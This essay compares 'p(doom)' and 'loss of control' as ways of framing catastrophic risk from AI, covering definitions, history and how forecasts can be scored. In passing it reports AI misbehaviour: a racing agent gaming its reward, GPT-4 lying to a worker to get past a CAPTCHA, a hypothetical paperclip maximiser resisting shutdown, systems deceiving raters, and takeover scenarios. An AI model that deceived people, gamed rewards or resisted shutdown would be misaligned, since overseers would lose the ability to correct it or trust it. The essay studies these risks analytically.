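# Probability of Doom or Loss of Control: Two Ways to Frame Catastrophic Risk from AI

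## Two ways of describing the danger from AI

"P(doom)" and "loss of control" are two terms for the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) might pose to humanity. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. People usually give it as a percentage. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the figure between 10% and 20%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, constrain or stop AI systems. The term refers to an event rather than a probability, though people can estimate how likely it is.

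Critics of p(doom) object that the number is ambiguous, that nobody can justify it and that it does not help anyone decide what to do. Some of them would rather discuss loss of control, which they regard as more certain and easier to act on. To judge that proposal, a reader needs to know why some researchers expect advanced AI to be dangerous.

### Why some researchers expect danger

People could misuse powerful AI to cause a catastrophe, for example by designing biological or chemical weapons or crippling infrastructure through cyberattacks. The danger in this case comes from the user, because the AI system does what it is asked to do. A catastrophe could also happen if AI systems act against human wishes and people fail to stop them. The case for taking this second danger seriously rests on two ideas, misalignment and superintelligence.

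Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It can arise because developers train a system to do well on a measure of success, such as a game score or a human rating, rather than writing out the behaviour they want. Where the measure differs from what they intended, the system follows the measure. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives the example of an agent trained on a racing game. Its developers rewarded it for points, expecting this to lead it to win, but it went round in circles collecting points instead of racing to the finish.

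A system can also take steps toward its goal that nobody asked for. Researchers told GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to hire a person to get it past a test that keeps automated programs off websites. They didn't tell it how to do this or instruct it to lie, but the model got a worker to help by claiming to be a human with impaired vision.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom carried this reasoning to its extreme in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his example, someone gives a vastly capable system the goal of making paper clips, and it takes resources from every other activity to do so. When people try to switch it off, it resists, because being switched off would mean fewer paper clips. Its survival becomes a subgoal although no one specified it. This thought experiment shows that a harmless-sounding goal does not guarantee harmless conduct, but it cannot show how likely such behaviour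 is.

The racing agent did no damage, and its developers could correct it by changing the reward. Misalignment is more worrying in more capable systems. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might foresee a correction and prevent it. Researchers who expect superintelligence often expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do AI research and build better systems, which then do the research better still. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and named it an "intelligence explosion".

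None of this settles whether a very capable system would in fact have bad goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, argued the point with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah in late 2021. MIRI published their exchange as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Shah listed the arguments for expecting misaligned goals, without endorsing them:

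- Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good ones.
- The feedback that people give in training is unlikely to express exactly the right goal, and even small errors could be fatal.
- Perfect feedback would still fit many bad goals, because a system might behave well until it was strong enough not to need to.
- The one known case of an intelligence that understands its own strategic position, humanity, does not pursue the goal that its "creator", natural selection, optimised for.

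Yudkowsky developed the last of these. Natural selection favoured whatever spread a person's genes, and for a long time human drives led people to do that well enough. Then people became capable of building Moon rockets, and built them without caring much about how many descendants they had. Their abilities still worked in new circumstances, but their drives no longer matched what natural selection favoured. Yudkowsky expects the same of AI. The other half of the reply was that human ratings contain systematic errors, so a system that learned perfectly what produces high ratings would also learn that deceiving the raters produces them.

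Shah accepted that powerful planning is dangerous when it aims at a bad goal, but doubted that the goal must be bad. Shah saw no particular reason to expect a system trained on safe tasks to behave well when it later faced dangerous ones, but no strong reason to expect it to behave badly either. Shah also thought that partial safeguards would keep working at higher levels of intelligence than Yudkowsky expected, and that people would coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest steps. Shah and Yudkowsky were both reasoning about systems that did not yet exist. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote for governments, judged that current systems showed early signs of abilities relevant to loss of control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, but not at levels that would enable it.

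### Catastrophes that happen once

An existential catastrophe is a disaster from which humanity can never recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be one of the worst events in history, but it would not qualify, because the survivors could rebuild. The term covers extinction and also some futures in which people survive, such as disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses the ability to shape its own future. An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes, could lead to disempowerment or extinction.

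Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, separated two of these steps, loss of control and mass death, in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", and says that in that event "most people could die". Someone asking for his p(doom) would have to decide whether loss of control alone counts as doom.

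A p(doom) is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly someone believes something. For example, a person with a credence of 10% in an existential catastrophe from AI is as confident of it as of drawing, at random, the only red ball from an urn of ten balls. Many familiar probabilities are instead frequencies. A forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" on a hundred days has done well if it rains on about thirty of them. A p(doom) can't be checked this way because an existential catastrophe happens at most once.

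Credences are personal, but they have to obey the rules of probability. Anyone who gives a catastrophe 10% must give its absence 90%. They must also fit together with conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event given that another happens. Taking superintelligence as the condition:

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe given superintelligence) + P(no superintelligence) × P(catastrophe given no superintelligence)

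Two people can give the same overall probability of catastrophe while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. One might think superintelligence is 50% likely, with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives and no chance otherwise, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0, or 10%. The other might be certain that superintelligence is coming and put the chance of catastrophe at 10% once it arrives, which also gives 10%.

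The rules make a set of credences consistent, but not necessarily correct. A single outcome is also weak evidence of who was right. People with credences of 1% and 10% both expect no catastrophe, so its absence would do little to show whose credence was better, and if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

### How "p(doom)" spread

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" comes from a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler. In a comment on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality with a strong interest in AI, Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). Tyler was writing about the end of the world in general. The examples included the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists had kept at a few minutes to midnight for over fifty years, and the attention the astronomer Martin Rees had won by putting a probability of 0.5 in a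 book. Tyler applied the term to AI in a 2010 comment, which warned readers interested in "p(DOOM)" against consulting an organisation that wanted their money to save the world. The organisation was MIRI, then under another name. The suspicion that people announce such numbers for their own benefit has lasted. When a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic gave a figure in September 2026, some of the public took it for what Axios called "fear marketing".

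The next known use is Shah's, on 6 November 2021, in the exchange with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had described a system that visibly begins to manipulate people. Shah replied that this could end in catastrophe if its programmers ignored the warning, and called the point "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that their disagreement over the probability might depend on it. Shah did not explain the term and Yudkowsky did not ask, so both probably knew it already. The exchange appeared online only in March 2022. It is unknown whether the phrase came from Tyler's comments or someone coined it independently.

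The term "P(doom)" spread beyond these circles in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. On 7 July, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits wrote in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* (2023) that executives and safety researchers had been offering predictions under that name for the past few months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described it as a term that "the critics and optimists share". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called himself optimistic about p(doom) scenarios while calling the underlying risk "actually pretty high". In September 2026, a public controversy over extinction risk introduced the term to millions of people.

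### How "loss of control" became an official term

The fear of machines escaping human control is much older. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) traces it to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The machines in the novel never take control, but the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited it when he raised that possibility in a piece published after his death. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, has "the Problem of Control" in its subtitle.

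The phrase "loss of control" reached a wide public in the same spring as p(doom). On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" the signatories asked. They also complained that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" and that not even the creators of AI systems could reliably control them. The letter thus applied the idea of control to civilisation, to competition between companies and to particular machines. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. The statement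 did not give a probability or use the word "control".

Official documents came to describe the danger as "loss of control". The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January by Bengio and colleagues, gave loss of control its own section, and the 2026 edition also covers it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, has a section on assessing the risk. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found the term in a California statute, a bill before the United States Senate and the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. They also found that definitions differ across these and other documents, including on whether people could ever regain control.

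### The questions in dispute

The terms "doom" and "loss of control" overlap but do not cover all the same events. If terrorists used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone, that would be doom from AI without loss of control. If an AI system escaped its operators and they recaptured it a month later at great expense, that would be a loss of control under some definitions, but nobody would call it doom. A comparison of the two framings therefore has to ask the same questions about each.

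Both framings can leave the event poorly defined. When a speaker gives a p(doom), a listener may not know which outcomes it includes, by what date, or what it assumes about the technology and people's efforts to prevent those outcomes. With loss of control, it may be unclear whose control is meant, over which systems, and how badly and for how long it must fail.

Both framings need justification. Hinton offers a probability himself, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Defenders of p(doom) need to say what such a guess is based on and why others should give it weight. Those who prefer to speak of loss of control need to say whether the more certain claim is that it could happen, that it will, or that it has already begun on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues report that experts also disagree widely about how likely loss of control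 is.

A framing can also be judged by whether it guides action. For p(doom), the test is whether a person would do anything differently at 20% than at 5%. For loss of control, it is whether the idea helps engineers decide what to measure or governments decide when to step in. Both terms also need to work outside specialist circles. Legislators need words that a company can comply with and a court can apply. Members of the public compare "10%" with the risks of aircraft and medicines, where almost nobody would accept such a figure, while inside a laboratory, as Axios observed, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

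## What event a probability of doom refers to

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". The statement is unusually clear because it includes both an event and a time span. Shendruk (2026) quotes it in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, but a few lines later restates it as a chance of more than 10% that AI destroys humanity by 2030, which leaves about four years instead of ten.

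Most reported figures are less clear than Hubinger's. In the article that gave Hinton's and Yampolskiy's numbers, Axios also reported a p(doom) of around 20% for Elon Musk and an estimate of 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure is for "a catastrophic outcome", which humanity might recover from. Axios doesn't say which outcome Musk meant, or by when, so a reader can't tell whether the two men disagree.

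In a LessWrong post, Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed some of the things people mean by the term:

- AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years.
- AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years.
- If people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, everyone dies shortly afterwards.
- If people build superintelligence, everyone dies shortly afterwards.

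King estimated that there were about ten more such events. Their probabilities, and the reasons behind them, can differ widely. Someone who doubts that language models can ever become AGI might give a tiny probability to death within ten years and a large one to death following AGI. Someone else who expects AGI to stay near the human level for a long time might worry about superintelligence but not about AGI. If these two people argue over a single number, they may never notice that they are answering different questions.

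### Which outcomes count as doom

"Doom" generally includes extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat the three as separate endpoints, because evidence for one is not evidence for another. A disaster that destroyed the world's institutions would cause extinction only if some further mechanism killed every survivor, since people live in so many different places and conditions. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without any disaster. The endpoints can also overlap, so adding their probabilities may count some futures twice.

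Some writers mean only extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk", short for existential risk, to mean the risk that AI drives humanity extinct. This narrow definition makes it simple to calculate how many lives a reduction in risk would save. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. The same calculation wouldn't work for disempowerment, because everyone might survive it.

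Bostrom's definition of existential risk is much wider and includes anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, describes a future in which AI systems leave humanity the Solar System and keep the rest of the four billion galaxies within reach. Bostrom's definition covers this future because humanity would have lost almost everything it could have had, but many people wouldn't call it doom. Someone who thinks such a future is likely can therefore have a p(doom) of 20% and put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 90% or more.

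Several readers of the post objected to the wide definition. One thought it absurd to put the loss of galaxies that humanity has never had in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive. Another used Bostrom's definition but took "drastic" to mean a loss of more than 99.999% of humanity's potential, so that a wonderful future would not count as a catastrophe merely because a better one was possible.

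A looser phrase still leaves the event unclear. The AI researcher Samuel Marks has written of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026) replied in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asking which outcomes are similarly bad.

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers for the mildest scenario that they would still call doom. The options included extinction, a future in which AI keeps about a thousand people on a space station forever, and one in which AI takes control without bloodshed while human welfare rises rapidly. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The median probability was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life, given AGI, and also 15% for disempowerment without mass loss of life. Someone who gave both estimates would have a p(doom) of 15% if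 only the first outcome counts as doom, and 30% if both do. The poll had too few respondents, with only five to seven on the disempowerment question, to show how common each definition is, but it did find that people who follow the subject closely use both.

Even an AI takeover is not doom on every definition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines doom as human extinction or permanent disempowerment and calculates it from four probabilities:

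p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that people develop AI powerful enough to transform the economy, and p₂ is the probability that such an AI takes over. p₃ is the probability that this AI is misaligned, and p₄ is the probability that it resists correction even though it is aligned. The paper counts the remaining case, a takeover by an aligned AI that accepts correction, as a future of abundance. Other people would call any takeover doom, because humanity would no longer be in charge.

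Christiano avoids this problem by giving separate probabilities for different outcomes. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the estimates he published in 2023. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, with 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He gave a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years. Takeover and deaths from other causes account for 31 points of that 46%, and the remaining 15 cover futures that go permanently wrong in some other way. His single p(doom) could therefore be 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which of these outcomes counts as doom.

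### By when, and under what conditions

A probability of doom also depends on the time span. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *p(doom)*, points out that human extinction is certain over unlimited time, because the universe will end. Marcus concludes that people must mean extinction soon, perhaps within a hundred years. That certainty applies to extinction from any cause. The probability that AI ever causes it can be well below 100%, since something else might kill everyone first. According to King, the podcast host Lex Fridman does use p(doom) for the chance that AI kills everyone at any time in the future. King also says that many people use the term for other dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change. A listener could then mistake a fear of engineered pandemics for a fear of AI.

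The choice of date matters most for people who expect slow change. If AI systems take power in 2039, making extinction unavoidable, and the last humans die in 2060, only the takeover happens by 2040. A forecaster who gives a probability of doom by 2040 has to say whether the deadline applies to the takeover or to extinction.

A person's probability of doom also depends on what they assume. Some people assume that superintelligence arrives and others don't, and people also differ in how they expect governments and companies to act. One person might give a low figure because they expect governments and companies to recognize the danger and slow down, while another might give a high figure because they don't expect this. The two could agree about how dangerous an unregulated race would be, but a listener who heard only the low figure might conclude that there was no need to slow down.

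"Doom" can also imply that escape is impossible, so "the probability that we're doomed" can mean the probability that nobody can now prevent a catastrophe. That probability is never higher than the probability that a catastrophe will happen, and it may be much lower. Someone who expects a catastrophe mainly because they expect governments to do nothing might put the probability that we're doomed close to zero, since governments could still act.

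Finally, a speaker may report either what their own reasoning implies, which King calls an "inside view", or what they believe after giving weight to people who disagree. In 2024 Hinton put the probability at more than 50% on his own impression and at 10% to 20% with everything considered. The difference matters when averaging published figures, because averaging figures that already take other people's opinions into account counts those opinions twice.

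### One set of beliefs, many numbers

A worked example shows how far these choices can move the answer. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2040. If it does, they think there is a 25% chance that governments will have a strong treaty in place to control it. They put the chance of an AI takeover at 6% with the treaty and 38% without it, and they expect half of all takeovers to end in extinction. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that AI can take over only if it is superintelligent, that it can cause extinction only by taking over, and that whatever follows superintelligence follows before 2040. Then:

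P(takeover given superintelligence) = 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.75 × 0.38 = 0.30

P(takeover by 2040) = 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15

P(extinction by 2040) = 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction by 2040 | 7.5% |
| Takeover by 2040 | 15% |
| Extinction, given superintelligence by 2040 | 15% |
| Takeover, given superintelligence by 2040 | 30% |
| Takeover, given superintelligence by 2040 and no treaty | 38% |
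| Takeover, given superintelligence by 2040 and a treaty | 6% |

The same person could honestly give any number in the table when asked "What is your p(doom)?", depending on how a survey words the question. The largest number is more than six times the smallest. The figure of 15% appears twice, for two different events, so identical answers may refer to different events.

New information would also affect the figures differently. If the person became certain that superintelligence would arrive by 2040, the top two figures would double and the other four would stay the same. If they learned that governments had signed the treaty, the chance of takeover given superintelligence would fall from 30% to 6%. None of the six figures covers what might happen after 2040, so estimating the person's probability that AI ever causes extinction would require asking them about more of their beliefs.

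### Is hidden ambiguity worse than open vagueness?

Critics of p(doom) object that a percentage hides how vague the event is. Someone who hears "I'm worried about AI" can tell that the statement is vague and may ask what the worry is. But two people who both say "40%" are likely to assume that they agree, though one may mean that everyone dies within ten years and the other that AI gradually takes over and treats people well. The two might then support quite different safeguards.

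The same confusion can produce a false disagreement. A reader of King's post illustrated this with an imaginary conversation. Alice and Bob both think that permanent disempowerment is very likely, and neither worries much that AI will kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and gives a p(doom) of 90%. Bob takes "doom" to mean extinction, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice now believes that Bob thinks disempowerment is unlikely, when he actually puts it at 95% and thinks AI is worth building anyway.

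Defenders of the term reply that people can define the event in a sentence when they ask or answer the question, for example as "the chance that AI kills everyone within twenty years of superintelligence". They add that in conversation, people usually start with a number and discuss it from there. They also argue that "I'm worried about AI" is no clearer than "my p(doom) is 50%". The worry could be about unemployment, and it could be slight or overwhelming, whereas someone who gives a p(doom) of 50% at least makes clear that they think something terrible is about as likely as not.

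The second reply is right about how much each statement conveys, but the critics are complaining about how much a listener thinks they have learned. The ambiguity can also obscure even the rough difference between a high number and a low one, as it does for Alice and Bob. Someone who expected AI to kill all but a few thousand people could truthfully put the probability of extinction near zero.

The first reply is stronger and answers most of the objection. Once speakers name the outcome, the date and the conditions, they can no longer mistake one question for another. Extinction can be defined almost exactly. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, it has happened if and only if no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Disempowerment and loss of control are harder to define because people have to judge which kinds of influence matter and whose. Failure to regain influence by a given date also doesn't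 prove that the loss is permanent.

The conditions attached to an estimate can be just as hard to state. In a discussion of his estimates, Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% given realistic efforts. But he doubted that "no effort" described a fully coherent situation, since even a company that cared only about making a good product would do some of the work. When a reader asked whether his takeover estimate covered only the first ten years, he replied that his views weren't precise enough to make the distinction.

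People also drop definitions when they repeat a number, as they did with Hubinger's ten years. When the definition is kept, it can show what a dispute is about. If Alice asked Bob what he meant by doom, she would learn that they expect nearly the same outcomes. They might still disagree about whether having AI is worth being disempowered, which is a question of values that estimating probabilities can't settle.

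## Whether the number can be justified

A forecaster can define doom precisely, put it at 10% and still have no good grounds for the 10%. Two computer scientists at Princeton University, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that nobody has good grounds for any such number. They don't mind academics forecasting extinction, or companies using the results. They object to governments relying on the forecasts, and their argument runs as follows:

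- Nothing similar enough to extinction from AI has happened before, so past events can't supply the probability.
- No theory of AI progress and its governance is reliable enough to calculate it from.
- That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can tell whose judgement to trust, because nobody can measure forecasting skill on rare and distant events.
- The people who publish estimates probably tend to overestimate.
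- A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a guess isn't one.

### Past cases and theories

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. The insurer could choose drivers of the same age, in the same city or with the same car, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimates might differ by only about 20%. Political events are harder to estimate. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, noted that no country had ever left the eurozone when Greece seemed about to in 2015, but that a forecaster could still treat the case as a failed negotiation or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths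 as reference classes. None of these helps much in estimating whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, thinks that past cases at least give a starting point. Most technologies don't destroy the world, so the probability for AI should start low. It should then go up, because AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts. This gives the direction of the adjustment but not its size. Comparing AI with earlier technologies might lead to a probability well below 1%, while comparing it with the arrival of humans among less intelligent species might lead to a far higher one. The fact that no past technology has killed everyone is also weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be here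 to observe it if one had. Past cases therefore don't rule out 0.1% or 20%, so the first premise holds.

A good enough theory can make up for a lack of precedents. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes says the chance of catching a suspect that night is exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the suspect is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts, and the only thing he can't predict is which one. Among real threats to humanity, asteroids come closest to this case. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Physicists can use data on nuclear tests, among other evidence, to estimate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture.

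Nobody has anything similar for AI. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of the essay, pointed out another difference. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids as if people would do nothing about it, and then ask how much a defence would reduce it. There is no such starting point for AI if, as Christiano suspected, a "no effort" case doesn't fully make sense. I think the second premise is the safest of the five.

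### What a personal judgement is worth

Without precedents or a theory, a forecaster can only weigh the arguments and name a number. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In one tournament, a fairly high estimate from an AI expert was at least 100 times a fairly low one from a superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

Alexander had defended such estimates a few months earlier. Suppose engineers study whether people can land on Mars before 2050 and conclude that it is "very unlikely". Landing on Pluto or in the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, but the three aren't equally unlikely. The engineers could invent more phrases to mark the differences, or they could say "5%" for Mars. The percentage doesn't imply that anyone has done a precise calculation. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does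 a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way. The number describes how likely each outcome is, and a listener can ask how much evidence supports it.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this. They accept that a probability for a unique event can be meaningful, and dispute only whether the ones for AI are reliable enough for policy. Alexander also goes too far when he writes that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* objects to his use of that figure. By the same reasoning, a person who knew nothing would give 50% each to AI killing everyone, AI ruling over everyone forever, and neither, which adds up to 150%.

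Yudkowsky raised an older objection to made-up numbers in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008). He criticised a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the world. The speaker gave a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 that the physicists' safety analysis was wrong, and at least 1 in 1,000 that the collider would destroy the world if so. The product is one in a million, but neither figure was based on measurement. Yudkowsky thought the figures lent authority to shaky reasoning and wrongly implied that another safety paper could lower the risk, when no paper could ever rule out a mistake. His rule was that "numbers should come from numbers", and that people with only a gut feeling should usually leave it as one, much as a fielder catches a ball without calculating where it will land.

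Most published p(doom) figures break this rule. A figure calculated from a formula still breaks it if every input is a guess, although the formula lets critics see which guess they reject. But Yudkowsky mainly worried about people using invented numbers to reach conclusions, while Alexander defended using numbers to tell others what one has concluded. A person can say "about 20%" to convey how worried they are without treating it as a measurement.

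Molly Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that probabilities also help people see why they disagree. In her example, one person puts extinction from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would move to one in a thousand. The pessimist, who gives it 80%, would move only to 10.2%, because they already expected the attack.

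The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. The sceptic gives a 1% chance of an attack and puts the risk after one at one in a thousand. That possibility alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the risk today, which is ten times the stated total of one in a million. The error supports Hickman's case in one way, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "extremely unlikely". It also shows how easily very small invented numbers mislead even people who work with forecasts.

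### Whether a track record could settle it

A forecaster who can't explain a number can still point to a record of good forecasts. People compare records using scoring rules, formulas that grade a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If someone gives rain 80% and it rains, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the logarithmic score is ln 0.8 = −0.22. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.64 and ln 0.2 = −1.61. Lower Brier scores and logarithmic scores closer to zero are better. Under both rules, forecasters can expect their best average score by stating the probability they believe.

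Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither rule can expose someone who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In each set the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and both forecasters know all of them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that each forecaster must make about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score. They conclude that exaggeration of this kind is "empirically undetectable".

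Their footnote gives enough of the reasoning to check. G does worse than F only on events whose true probability p is below 0.01. On such an event, F's average advantage is:

Logarithmic score: p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99)

Brier score: (0.01 − p)²

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which G is as good as F, the advantage comes to about 0.01²/4 = 0.000025 for the logarithmic score and 0.01³/3 = 0.00000033 for the Brier score. Luck can easily hide differences this small. The variance of a single score, V, measures how much scores vary from one question to the next. It is 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score, where the footnote uses about 0.1 for both. If each forecaster answers N questions, the gap between their average scores has a variance of 2V/N. For F to win 95% of the time, the average advantage d must be 1.645 times the square root of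 that variance, so:

N = 1.645² × 2V / d²

This gives about 2 billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. The footnote keeps only the powers of 0.01 and drops the constants, so its first figure is about twenty times too low and its second is about right. So far, the corrected arithmetic supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

But most of the luck comes from giving F and G different questions. A forecaster who happens to get many near-certainties will score better than one who gets many toss-ups, whatever their skill. If F and G answer the same questions, as competitors in a tournament normally do, they score identically on 99% of them. On the rest, F gains up to about 0.01 in logarithmic score each time the event doesn't happen, and loses ln(0.01/p) when it does. The variance of this difference, over all questions, is about 0.01²/4 = 0.000025, which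 happens to equal F's average advantage. There is now only one series of differences, so the factor of 2 disappears:

N = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

For the Brier score, the variance of the difference is about 0.01⁴/3, and the same calculation gives about 81,000 questions. These figures are rough because, among 108,000 questions, about 1,080 would concern events with probabilities below 1%, and only five or so of those would happen, too few for the bell curve used to get 1.645 to be accurate. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 140,000 questions. A tournament that asked only about events with probabilities below 1% would need about a hundredth as many.

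| Forecasts needed for a 95% chance that F beats G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor, different questions | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with the constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all on events below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

G's error is also mild. The events that G exaggerates have an average probability of 0.5%, so G typically doubles the true probability. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million, and that error is easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated long shots and none happens. If 1% were right, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred long shots are therefore enough to cast doubt on the forecaster, as long as someone checks them separately instead of pooling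 them with thousands of ordinary questions, which would hide the error.

So exaggeration of small risks is detectable in principle, but the calculation can't show that skill at forecasting other unlikely events carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would take the record as a reason to believe it. This part of their argument doesn't depend on F and G, and it is much harder to answer.

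Hickman answers by looking at forecasts closer to the subject. A group that repeatedly predicts AI progress correctly probably understands something about it, while someone who is repeatedly surprised by it is a poor guide to where it will lead. She also cites Metaculus forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The probability of an invasion before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% on 28 January 2022, then jumped to 70% on 11 February. Two days before that jump, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. One success proves little, but it is an example of a group forecasting an event with few close precedents.

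Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can forecast AI milestones and their economic effects. But a good record of forecasting AI progress is evidence that someone can predict whether superintelligence will arrive, and only weak evidence that they can predict whether it would cause a catastrophe. As AI improves, forecasters may come to agree that superintelligence is close and still give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of a hundred.

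Forecasts about 2100 also can't be graded for decades, so researchers have tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It produced forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies that were as good as those produced by ordinary scoring. But when there is little evidence, forecasters may score best by staying near the last published median, in which case their agreement is not evidence about the risk.

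### Whether the estimates are too high

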